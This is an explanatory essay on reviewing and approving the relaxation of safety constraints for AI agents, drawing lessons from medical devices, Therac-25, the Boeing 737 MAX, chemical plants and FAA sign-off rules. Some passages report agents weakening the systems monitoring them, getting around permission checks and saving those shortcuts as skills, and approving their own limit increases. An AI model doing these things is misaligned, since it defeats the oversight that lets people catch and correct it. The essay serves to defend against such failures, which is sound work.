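Medical-device manufacturers follow the international standard ISO 14971. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer writes down in advance how much it will accept. It then describes the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards and estimates their risks. Manufacturers often calculate the probability of harm by multiplying the chance *P*₁ that a hazardous situation arises by the chance *P*₂ that it leads to harm. For example, if one in 5,000 refund requests to an AI agent comes from a stolen account, and the agent would pay a quarter of those, the probability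 of a loss is 1/5,000 × 1/4, or 1 in 20,000 per request.

If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must try to reduce it first through a safer design, then through protective measures such as alarms or automatic cut-offs, and only then through warnings and training. It must also check whether each measure creates new risks. For an AI agent, a spending limit enforced by the payment service is closer to a safe design, while a limit written in the agent's instructions is closer to a warning. Replacing the payment service's limit with a written instruction therefore weakens the safeguard, even if the dollar amount stays the same.

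### Counting the layers of protection

Layer-of-protection analysis, common in the chemical industry, gives a number rather than the rough category a matrix gives. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous fault occurs, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each protection fails when needed.

Suppose a fault occurs once every ten years, or 0.1 times per year. An operator fails to respond to the alarm with probability 0.1, an automatic shutdown fails with probability 0.01, and a relief valve fails with probability 0.01. The expected accident rate is then

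0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year,

or one accident per million years. Without the automatic shutdown, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or one per 10,000 years. The risk has become a hundred times greater, but the plant would still have only about a 0.1% chance of an accident over the next decade. Its managers could remove the shutdown, see no accident for their whole careers and conclude that they never needed it.

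The multiplication is valid only if the protections fail independently. Suppose a tenth of the shutdown's failures come from a cause that also disables the relief valve, such as a missed maintenance visit. The chance that both fail is then about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.00108, instead of 0.0001, so the accident rate is about 11 times the original estimate. If every failure disabled both, the pair would protect no better than one alone. The FAA's manual gives two examples of shared causes of failure, a battery that powers two pieces of equipment and faulty software that runs on two computers.

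AI agents often have such shared weaknesses. If a company builds its filter on the same model as the agent, the same message may deceive both. A human reviewer isn't fully independent either. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a reviewer who reads a coding agent's explanation along with its code may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that a persistent attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of getting through at least once. Entering that filter in the calculation as 0.01 would therefore understate the risk.

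Nobody has good numbers to multiply for the most serious AI accidents. Carlucci and colleagues rejected this kind of calculation for loss of control over an AI system because there is no accepted way to divide such an event into steps and no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate. The calculation is still useful for comparing a system with and without a safeguard, because reviewers must name the remaining layers and say why each should work.

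### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much more intense electron beam at a piece of metal, so a patient could receive a massive overdose if that beam came on without the metal in place. Earlier models used software mainly for convenience. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the Therac-25 relied on software completely, and its designers removed many of the hardware interlocks that physically stop the beam when the machine is set up wrongly.

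*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-25 gave six people massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and that some of them died. Only 11 of the machines were in use. A summary by the computer scientist Dror Feitelson traces the accidents to race conditions, errors that depend on the order in which parts of a program run. An operator's quick correction at the keyboard could leave the machine in a dangerous state.

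According to Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the first safety analysis left out the software, even though the software now had almost all of the responsibility for safety. When problems began, investigators assumed that the hardware was to blame and examined only that. Leveson's *Medical Devices* points out that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the company developed and checked the software is incomplete.

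The older Therac-20 had a similar software error, but its interlocks prevented overdoses. Its good safety record was therefore evidence that the software and interlocks were safe together, but little evidence that the software was safe alone. Similarly, an AI agent may have never done anything harmful because a permission setting blocked its mistakes. Before a company removes the setting on the basis of the agent's clean record, reviewers should check the log of blocked attempts. If no log exists, the company should keep one for a while first.

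### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like the earlier models. If the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was originally designed to work only at high speeds and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests, Boeing found that the airplane handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

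AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development* adds that the original design used several kinds of sensor to prevent false activation. In the version that entered service, wrong data from a single angle-of-attack sensor could activate MCAS, according to an FAA conclusion quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee. The changes therefore let MCAS act more strongly, in more situations and on less evidence. Each was a relaxation, even though MCAS was not an AI agent.

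After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing analyzed failures for Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the airplane with Revision E. The team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

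Boeing did not update the analysis because it considered high speed the critical case and assumed the existing analysis covered the less critical one. But the Indonesian report on the first crash, quoted by the Anchorage Daily News (2019), found that the higher limit allowed much more stabilizer movement than the original safety assessment had specified. The report also blamed the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a parts supplier.

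The assessment relied on pilots to correct a false activation. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second for a pilot to notice a problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who took a little over nine seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees. The JATR team found no studies to support the four-second figure, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Boeing also assumed that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position each time.

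Boeing rated an unintended activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it didn't test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations in a simulator, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Those tests might have shown that the rating was too low. An AI company could make the same mistake if it rates relaxing a constraint as low risk and then uses that rating to justify skipping the tests.

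Boeing also studied the combined effects of sensor failures, but only for the worst combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor fails completely and the other gives wrong readings. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so adding MCAS didn't change the result and Boeing didn't update the study. The JATR team concluded that this approach missed the dangers of a single faulty sensor, which is rated less severe but is much more likely.

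One of the probabilities was also questionable. To show that a hazardous failure was rarer than 1 in 10 million, the assessment multiplied the chance of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, the chance that the airplane would be in a certain part of its flight range. The team thought the figure in the FAA's guidance was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this purpose. Using it here had the same effect in the calculation as adding a layer of protection.

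FAA staff could have questioned these assumptions, but many didn't know about the change. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that at a 2012 technical meeting, two lines in 482 slides mentioned MCAS. AINonline (2020) reports that Boeing later submitted no certification documents on the modifications, and that FAA flight-test staff knew about the modifications but key certification engineers said they did not.

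### The CONDEA Vista reactor

The 1998 explosion at the CONDEA Vista plant followed the misunderstood one-line instruction about steam, but the plan to clear the reactor was already dangerous. Three months earlier, the plant had begun adding powdered aluminum to the reactor instead of aluminum chloride. The powder was denser, and this and early overfeeding left a sludge that blocked the outlet.

According to the CSB, a plant chemist first mixed fresh aluminum powder with water and saw no reaction. A sample of the sludge did react, producing heat and a white gas, but the chemist still judged water a suitable solvent. He and an engineer recommended adding eight parts of water to one part of solids as quickly as possible, so that the water would absorb the heat.

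The gas could escape freely in the laboratory. The reactor had vents and a relief system but was much more enclosed, and it held far more sludge. Scale matters because heat production grows with volume, while cooling through the walls grows with surface area. A vessel of the same shape but ten times as wide holds 1,000 times as much material and has only 100 times as much wall, so each pound has a tenth as much wall to cool it.

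Staff added the water and saw the temperature rise by 5 to 10°C and level off. The chemist and engineer then went home. The sensor was in a stagnant pipe outside the reactor, so its reading was misleading. That night the steam reacted with the aluminum and aluminum chloride in the sludge, causing an explosion that did about $13 million in damage. The CSB concluded that a hazard analysis could have helped identify the problems.

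A test of an AI agent can mislead in similar ways. Like a trial in a small, open flask, fifty polite conversations with simulated customers may not reveal the problems that arise in use, when the agent may face thousands of customers at once, some of whom share tricks. A count of complaints may also miss the problem, as the badly placed sensor at CONDEA Vista did, because people who receive money they aren't owed don't complain.

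### Reviewing a relaxed constraint

For an AI agent, reviewers should first find out why someone added the constraint. The edit history, incident reports and the people who wrote the rule may help. Suppose they learn that finance set the $50 limit after a series of false claims about lost parcels, most of them for $70 to $90. Whoever proposes raising the limit then has to explain what will stop such claims now. If nobody can find a reason for the constraint, reviewers should treat its purpose as unknown rather than assume it had none.

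Reviewers should then list every harm the constraint prevents, including those its author never considered. The $50 limit, for example, also reduces losses from stolen accounts and from the model's own errors. Reviewers can find such harms by using the HAZOP table above, or by replaying past requests that the limit sent to a supervisor and seeing which ones the supervisor refused.

Other protections may depend on the constraint. The fraud team may check only one small refund in 100 because none can exceed $50, or an engineer may have set an alarm on daily refunds using last year's totals. For the 737 MAX, Boeing had carried over from earlier models its assumptions about how pilots respond to a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The JATR team found that MCAS invalidated these assumptions in some conditions, because the same fault could now also move the stabilizer. Reviewers can look for these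 dependencies by asking the owner of each remaining protection what would have to change if the constraint were removed.

Finally, they should test the relaxed agent with the model, instructions and tools it will have in use, but with fake money. The tests should include refunds at the full new limit, long conversations, repeated requests and customers who lie. Testers should also switch off the other protections one at a time, to learn whether each works by itself. The rarer a failure has to be, the more tests they need. Someone with the authority to do so must then decide whether to accept the residual risk.

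### Hazard analysis of AI agents

Most recent work on AI agents uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It grew out of Leveson's theory that accidents in complex software systems mostly begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains. An STPA has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
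2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. An action may be unsafe if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action.

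Suppose the action is a supervisor's command to stop the refund agent. The supervisor might never send it, might send it during a harmless surge in returns, might send it too late, or might restart the agent before anyone has fixed the fault. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that errors of timing and duration could be especially hard to overcome, because an AI system can act much faster than the people controlling it.

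Carlucci and colleagues found this problem when they applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a typical AI company. In one of their scenarios, a safety team correctly decides to stop the agent, but the company's approval process delays the command until after the harm. In another, the warning arrives late. They note a 30-minute monitoring delay in the public material they used. In that time, a refund agent that made one bad $50 payment every two seconds would make 900 of them, and the company would lose $45,000.

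They also found that the published safety policies they studied name someone who may expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. They found that protections can also weaken gradually as staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never catch anything and leave review rules unchanged while the workload grows. Each decision seems reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures and weaken several protections at once, so the protections become less independent over time. A model upgrade can have the same effect immediately if the company tuned its monitoring to the old model.

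These are possibilities, not observed events. The researchers used public documents to describe a generic company, and they say that other analysts might find different hazards. They didn't rank the hazards, because that would require data only the AI companies have.

Doshi and colleagues came closer to something a company could enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. A user books a treatment appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then emails the user's colleagues the reason. Each tool works correctly, and no attacker is involved.

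The researchers listed the people affected, what each of them values and how the agent could harm those values. From this they derived two requirements: emails must not reveal private information without permission, and the agent must promptly tell attendees about any change. They turned these into precise rules about which data may flow into an email and which tool call must follow another. Software outside the agent would check every tool call against the rules, then block, require or allow the call, or ask the user.

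They then built a formal model of the system and used the program Alloy to search all possible sequences of actions up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the participants. This is a stronger result than passing a sample of tests, but it applies to the model and not yet to a working agent. It also depends on correct labels, so an appointment wrongly marked "public" could still leak. The main attraction for change management is that a reviewer could relax one rule in the model and rerun the search to see which harmful sequences become possible.

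Simpler hazard lists can fail to show how one hazard affects another. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) rates many hazards separately and gives excessive trust by users a low severity. That may be right if the user only reads the agent's answers. But if a user's confirmation is the last barrier before a payment, excessive trust removes a layer of protection and should be rated as more severe.

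The main drawback of STPA is the work it takes. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At five minutes each, reading the scenarios would take almost 27 hours. A company could reduce the work by analyzing the whole agent once and then revisiting only the control actions that a change affects, though it would still need to check for new interactions.

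AI models can help with parts of a hazard review. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at exploring problems systematically with a checklist. Carlucci and colleagues used them to suggest scenarios, but warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such AI tools and identifies hazards the tools introduce, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis. If an agent helps write the case for relaxing its own constraints, a person should check its description of the system against the actual settings before the review begins.

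## Who may approve a change

In most industrial procedures, the person who decides whether to accept the residual risk did not request or review the change, and riskier changes need approval from more senior people.

The refund agent shows why this takes three roles. The support manager who wants to raise the refund limit from $50 to $100 will benefit from shorter queues, while any extra fraud comes out of another department's budget. Reviewers from the fraud team would be blamed for new losses but get no credit for the time saved, so they may object too readily. The approver should be someone who is responsible for both the queues and the losses, such as the head of operations.

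At chemical plants this separation is common practice, but OSHA's rule doesn't require it. Air traffic control is more exact about who signs.

### Signatures in air traffic control

The Air Traffic Organization (ATO) is the part of the FAA that runs American air traffic control. Its safety manual distinguishes four kinds of signature. A safety specialist may sign to confirm that the analysis is technically sound, and must if the local office requires it. One manager signs to approve the review document, and another signs to accept the risk. Whoever has to provide each new protection signs for it.

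How senior the signers must be depends on the size of the risk and the reach of the change. A local change affects at most three facilities in one region, or a single piece of equipment in one district. A change is national if, for example, it applies across the country or modifies safety policy. The table shows the main signatures listed in the FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2022). The notes to the list in the July 2026 edition are almost the same. "Risk" here means the risk before any new protections, and the "safety policy director" is a senior official in the ATO's safety office.

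| Reach | Risk | Who approves the document | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Low or medium | Support managers at the affected facilities | The managers of those facilities |
| Local | High | A headquarters or regional director, and the safety policy director | The vice president of the affected unit |
| National | Low or medium | A headquarters manager from the group proposing the change, and the safety policy director | Headquarters directors of the affected units |
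| National | High | Headquarters directors of the affected units, and the safety policy director | Vice presidents of the affected units |

Proposing and approving aren't completely separate, since a manager from the proposing group approves the document for some national changes. But the safety policy director must also sign it, and the units that will be exposed to the risk must accept that risk. A private company that runs a control tower under contract may propose a change, but an FAA manager, not the company, must accept the risk.

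Even a vice president can accept a high risk only if new protections are expected to reduce it to medium or low before the change goes ahead.

Some changes also need approval from the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, which is part of the FAA but independent of the ATO. Under the 2026 edition of the FAA's safety manual, the Service must approve the protections against any hazard whose initial risk is high, changes to the rules on how far apart aircraft must stay, and changes to the manual itself. The 2022 edition was narrower on the last point, listing only certain guidance documents.

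The rule about the manual matters because an organization that can rewrite its approval procedure alone can avoid any signature the procedure requires. It could reclassify high risks as medium, or let a facility manager sign in place of a vice president. An AI company has the same weakness. If the head of operations must approve refund limits above $75, the support manager shouldn't be able to change that threshold.

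The distinction between local and national changes also applies to AI agents. A company that raises its own agent's refund limit exposes itself and its customers to risk, whereas a developer that retrains a model to refuse fewer requests changes every agent built on that model. The developer's change therefore needs higher-level approval, even if its effect on each agent is small.

### What a signature commits the signer to

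A manager who approves an ATO review document affirms that the reviewers followed the procedure, that their assumptions are reasonable and that their findings are complete and accurate. This signature doesn't authorize the change or accept any risk.

The person who accepts the risk confirms that they understand the hazards, the planned protections, the predicted residual risk and the plan for monitoring it. They remain accountable after the change and must make sure staff put the protections in place, collect the data and compare the results with the prediction.

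Whoever signs for a protection commits to providing it, so the FAA requires the signature of a manager who can fund it. The protection must be in place before the change or at the same time, even if the risk is medium or low. If the Air Traffic Organization (ATO) later decides to drop a protection, it must contact the review panel and record its reasons and any panel member's dissent. Directors may delegate their signatures only to their deputies.

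Adding a hazard, altering a protection or changing the predicted residual risk requires new signatures, but updating a chart or clarifying the wording does not. One weakness is that if the risk turns out higher than predicted, the person who accepted it may simply accept the higher figure instead of adding protections, provided it isn't in the high category. Doing so still requires a revised document and new signatures, so the decision is at least visible.

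By comparison, a person who clicks "approve" on a one-line edit to an AI agent's settings commits to very little. For the refund limit, a comparable signed statement might read: "I expect up to $2,000 a month in extra losses. The fraud team will check one in 20 refunds above $50, and I will review the losses every week." If the extra losses reach $5,000 in a month, everyone can see that the prediction was wrong and who has to act.

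### Who changes AI constraints today

AI developers set some constraints for all their customers, mostly through documents that guide training and through safety policies that determine which protections a model needs.

Anthropic uses its constitution, published in January 2026, to train its Claude models and describe how they should behave. The company writes and revises the document, and has asked Claude models for feedback on drafts. The constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say where views about safety conflict. This provision places the company's decision above the model's, but does not specify which people inside the company must approve an amendment.

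Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2025, had a clearer procedure for changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, proposed them, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the board's members. This separated proposing from approving, although the chief executive also sits on the board. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a section on governance, a procedure for external review of the company's risk reports and a changelog going back to 2023.

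Version 3.0 had already added a stricter rule for going ahead with a model partly because of its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what other companies' models already pose. Both the board and the Trust must approve such a decision, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The FAA similarly requires more senior approval as risk rises, but this rule depends on the type of argument rather than the level of risk. That is sensible, because "others are doing it anyway" could justify almost any relaxation.

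Under OpenAI's safety policy, an advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, has the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversee the framework and recommend safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same group. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

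The 2025 framework also specifies in advance that OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions for doing so are met. It must first confirm that the situation has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

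OpenAI's Model Spec, the counterpart to Anthropic's constitution, gives each instruction a level of authority. Some rules come from OpenAI, and nobody else can override them. Companies building on the model can change others, and users can change the remaining defaults. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and publishes new versions, so the levels restrict those companies and users but not OpenAI.

Often, anyone who can edit a deployed agent's settings file can change its settings without further approval. One engineer can propose a new limit, judge it safe and save it. A company can partly remedy this by keeping the agent's instructions and limits in the kind of system software teams use to store code, which can refuse a change until a second person approves it. Some agents also support central settings that individual users can't override. Neither measure helps if the second person approves every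 change, or if someone can edit the running agent directly.

### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification" to this framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The law doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer is the first to judge which changes count.

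The law requires the framework to describe the company's internal governance but doesn't specify who must approve a modification. The developer can also publish its justification up to a month after the change takes effect, so a developer about to break a promise in its framework could weaken the promise first and explain why later. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance. In practice, it makes a relaxation public and requires the developer to give reasons that journalists, customers and regulators can criticize.

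The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out more detailed duties than California's. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that follows the code must give every update to its safety framework a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. It must send the European AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. It must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the risks from its models are unacceptable.

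The code is also more specific about roles. It treats a company as having divided responsibility properly if:

- a board committee or other independent body oversees risk management;
- executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates;
- a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and has no responsibility for research or products; and
- an internal auditor or similar person reports to the board on whether the system works.

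Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements. The third condition is the closest to industrial practice, since it separates the person who checks the risk from the product's deadlines. But the chief risk officer monitors and supports, and has no veto under the code.

The rule for changing a model is stricter than the rule for changing the framework. If a deliberate change materially undermines the company's case that the model's risks are acceptable, Samwald and colleagues require a full new risk assessment before release. Their examples of relevant changes include further training and access to additional tools. Giving an agent a new tool could therefore require a reassessment even if the model's weights stay the same.

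Neither the EU nor California requires a developer to get outside approval before weakening its framework. The developer has to tell the AI Office within days, or the Californian public within a month. The ATO, by contrast, needs its overseer's approval to change its safety manual. Requiring approval for AI developers' changes would be a stronger check, but the regulator would need enough expert staff to answer quickly. It could also delay improvements, unless it applied only to changes that weaken the framework.

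### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI explained that someone had made an unauthorized modification to Grok's written instructions at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific answer on a political topic. The edit had bypassed the company's review process.

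Someone had made a similar edit in February, instructing Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks so that employees couldn't edit them without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

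Less than two months later, in July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI traced this to an update that had been active for 16 hours and had restored old instructions. Some of these told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok tended to match extremist posts. xAI apologized, removed the old instructions, restructured the system and published the new version.

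The two incidents call for different remedies. The May change lacked a required approval, and the remedy is a technical barrier that stops anyone from changing the live instructions alone. xAI didn't describe the July update as unauthorized, so the checks it had promised either didn't cover that update or didn't catch the problem. A second reader might well have found the wording harmless. Testing the updated bot on a few hundred hostile posts would have been more informative than a second reading, so an approver needs the results of a hazard review as well as the text of the change.

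### Why an agent should not approve its own relaxation

An agent that can edit its own settings could combine all three roles, and may do so by misreading an instruction. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that keep and build on their own changes. In one example, a coding agent finds a way around a permission check, finishes its task and gets a high score. The failure ends there unless the agent saves the method as a reusable skill, in which case later tasks repeat it and a model trained on those tasks may learn the same shortcut. The decision to keep a change therefore matters more than the first mistake.

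Their main rule is to keep the power to approve a lasting update separate from the ability to propose it. For instance, an agent may suggest a new skill but may not edit the security tests or expand its own permissions. Tests in an isolated copy provide evidence for the decision, but passing them doesn't authorize the change.

Self-approval fails because whatever persuades an agent to take an action can also persuade it to raise the limit on that action. Suppose a customer's message convinces the refund agent that a $400 refund is urgent. If the agent can raise its own limit, it will probably find the increase justified for the same reason. The limit then protects only against mistakes the agent would have noticed anyway. Agents can also be wrong about what people have approved, and Gong and colleagues cite a benchmark that links false memories of permission to unauthorized actions.

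Asking a second AI model to approve is better, but it may share the first one's blind spots. The paper requires the most separation for changes to the tests or to the approval procedure itself. Only an authority that the proposed change can't modify or replace may approve them. The overseer's approval of changes to the FAA's manual follows the same principle.

The paper also offers a way to measure whether an approval process favors risky changes. Suppose proposal *k* makes up a share *q*ₖ of the proposals and a share *p*ₖ of those accepted, and testers find that it carries risk *r*ₖ. The shift caused by selection is

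Δ = Σ *p*ₖ*r*ₖ − Σ *q*ₖ*r*ₖ.

If two equally common proposals lead to harmful actions 10% and 30% of the time, their average risk is 20%. A process that always picks the second has a shift of 10 percentage points above that average. This could happen if the approver looks only at how many tasks the agent completes. To calculate the shift, a company must keep its rejected proposals and test them the same way as the accepted ones, which few approval records would allow.

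An agent can still take part in the process. It can point out that supervisors approve nearly every $60 refund, propose a higher limit and collect the evidence. Letting it tighten its own limits when something looks wrong also does little harm, as long as it reports the change and a person decides when to restore the original limits.

### How well people approve

Moving the decision to a person helps only if the person really makes it. Much of the evidence concerns permission prompts, in which an agent asks to take a single action. These prompts matter for constraints too, because a user who clicks "always allow" approves relaxing a constraint on the spot.

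Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably fine, so a user who reads every prompt would accept almost as many as one who has stopped reading and accepts everything. The acceptance rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether users are reading the prompts.

Older experiments suggest that people pay less attention to automation when its reliability is constant and they have other work to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people operate a flight simulation with several tasks, including watching an automatic monitoring system for failures. Participants caught 82% of the failures when the system's reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. People whose only task was to watch the automation detected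 failures very well under both conditions. A supervisor who approves an agent's requests between other jobs usually has the same combination of steady automation and other work.

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. People also become less likely to act on warnings as the warnings are repeated. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians' likelihood of accepting an automatic reminder about a patient's care fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a visit.

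Expertise only partly protects an approver from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. An approver can guard against this bias by recording a first judgment before reading the agent's recommendation.

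These findings support the common objection that signing an approval becomes a formality. A signature given without checking does some harm, because everyone else assumes that somebody has checked. Industry has the same problem. Before a 2015 explosion at a refinery in Torrance, California, staff relied on an approval written for a job in 2012.

One answer is to send people fewer requests, keeping the riskier ones. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions can't reach anything important, makes some requests unnecessary. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. A classifier, a separate model that sorts requests, can also handle the routine ones. In Anthropic's tests, its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond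 what its user wanted.

A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe. If a person reads them all and misses 30% of the unsafe ones, as in the search for rare tools, three get through. If a classifier with Anthropic's error rates chooses which requests the person sees, it lets through 1.7 unsafe requests on average and sends the person the other 8.3, along with about four harmless ones. The person then reads about 12 requests, most of them unsafe, and might miss 7% of the unsafe ones, or 0.6, bringing the total that get through to 2.3.

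| | Requests the person reads | Unsafe requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Person reads everything | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Classifier chooses first | About 12 | 2.3 |

The error rates come from very different tasks, so the totals are only illustrative. Still, the person's work falls by almost 99%, while the number of unsafe requests that get through falls by less than a quarter. The classifier accounts for most of the remaining misses, and the person never sees them. Part of the time saved should therefore go to checking a random sample of the requests the classifier let through.

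A classifier also shouldn't decide which relaxations of a constraint need a person's approval. One wrong refund costs at most the limit, but a wrongly raised limit affects every later refund. Relaxations are much rarer than individual requests, so a company can send every significant one to a person and allow enough time to read it. AIChE notes that sites with many changes may need more people to handle them. If change requests arrive faster than the approvers can study them, the company should add approvers or make fewer changes. If the procedure also sets conditions, such as passing a test, the approver shouldn't be able to override a failed one by signing.

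## Temporary relaxations and expired approvals

People often ask to weaken a safeguard briefly, to test a sensor, finish a repair or get through a busy weekend. These requests are easy to approve because the harm seems limited and someone is usually waiting. But people may leave a temporary change in place after the reason for it has gone, or reuse an old approval after conditions have changed.

OSHA's appendix to its chemical rule warns that temporary changes tend to become permanent unless the company sets a time limit and monitors it. Temporary changes need the same review as any other change, and the management-of-change procedure must also ensure that equipment and procedures return to their original condition afterwards.

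### How much risk a short relaxation adds

The added risk is the increase in the accident rate multiplied by the time the safeguard is off:

added risk = (*r*ₒff − *r*ₒn) × *t*.

In the earlier layer-of-protection example, the plant's expected accident rate was 0.000001 per year with its automatic shutdown and 0.0001 without it. Switching the shutdown off for eight hours adds 0.000099 × 8/8,760, or about one chance in 11 million of an accident. That is tiny, but it is 9% of the plant's normal risk for a whole year. Twelve such periods in a year, or a single one lasting 3.7 days, would roughly double the annual risk. A company should therefore add up the hours the shutdown is off instead of judging each request alone.

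The same formula gives a time limit. If the managers will accept 10% more risk this year, the shutdown can be off for just under nine hours in total. The limit rises to about four days if they add a compensating measure, such as a second operator who watches the pressure gauge and would miss one dangerous rise in ten. The longer limit applies only if the second operator is independent of the first, whose response to the alarm already counts as a layer of protection.

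The calculation assumes that faults are equally likely at all times, but people often switch safeguards off during start-up or maintenance, when faults are more common. If faults are ten times as frequent during those eight hours, the added risk is also ten times as large, or about 90% of a normal year's risk.

The length of a temporary permission is often a poor measure of the exposure it creates for an AI agent. Suppose a company expects a higher refund limit to cost $2,000 in a typical month. Three days at that limit should cost about $200, but if a sale brings ten times the usual requests on those days, the cost is about $2,000. Fraudsters who hear about the higher limit may also hurry to use it. A temporary permission should therefore limit the number or total value of the agent's actions as well as how long the permission lasts.

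### Bypassing an interlock

Bypassing an interlock, such as an automatic shutdown, means disabling it temporarily, usually for testing, maintenance or start-up. The international standard IEC 61511 covers automatic safety systems in the process industries, including how to bypass them.

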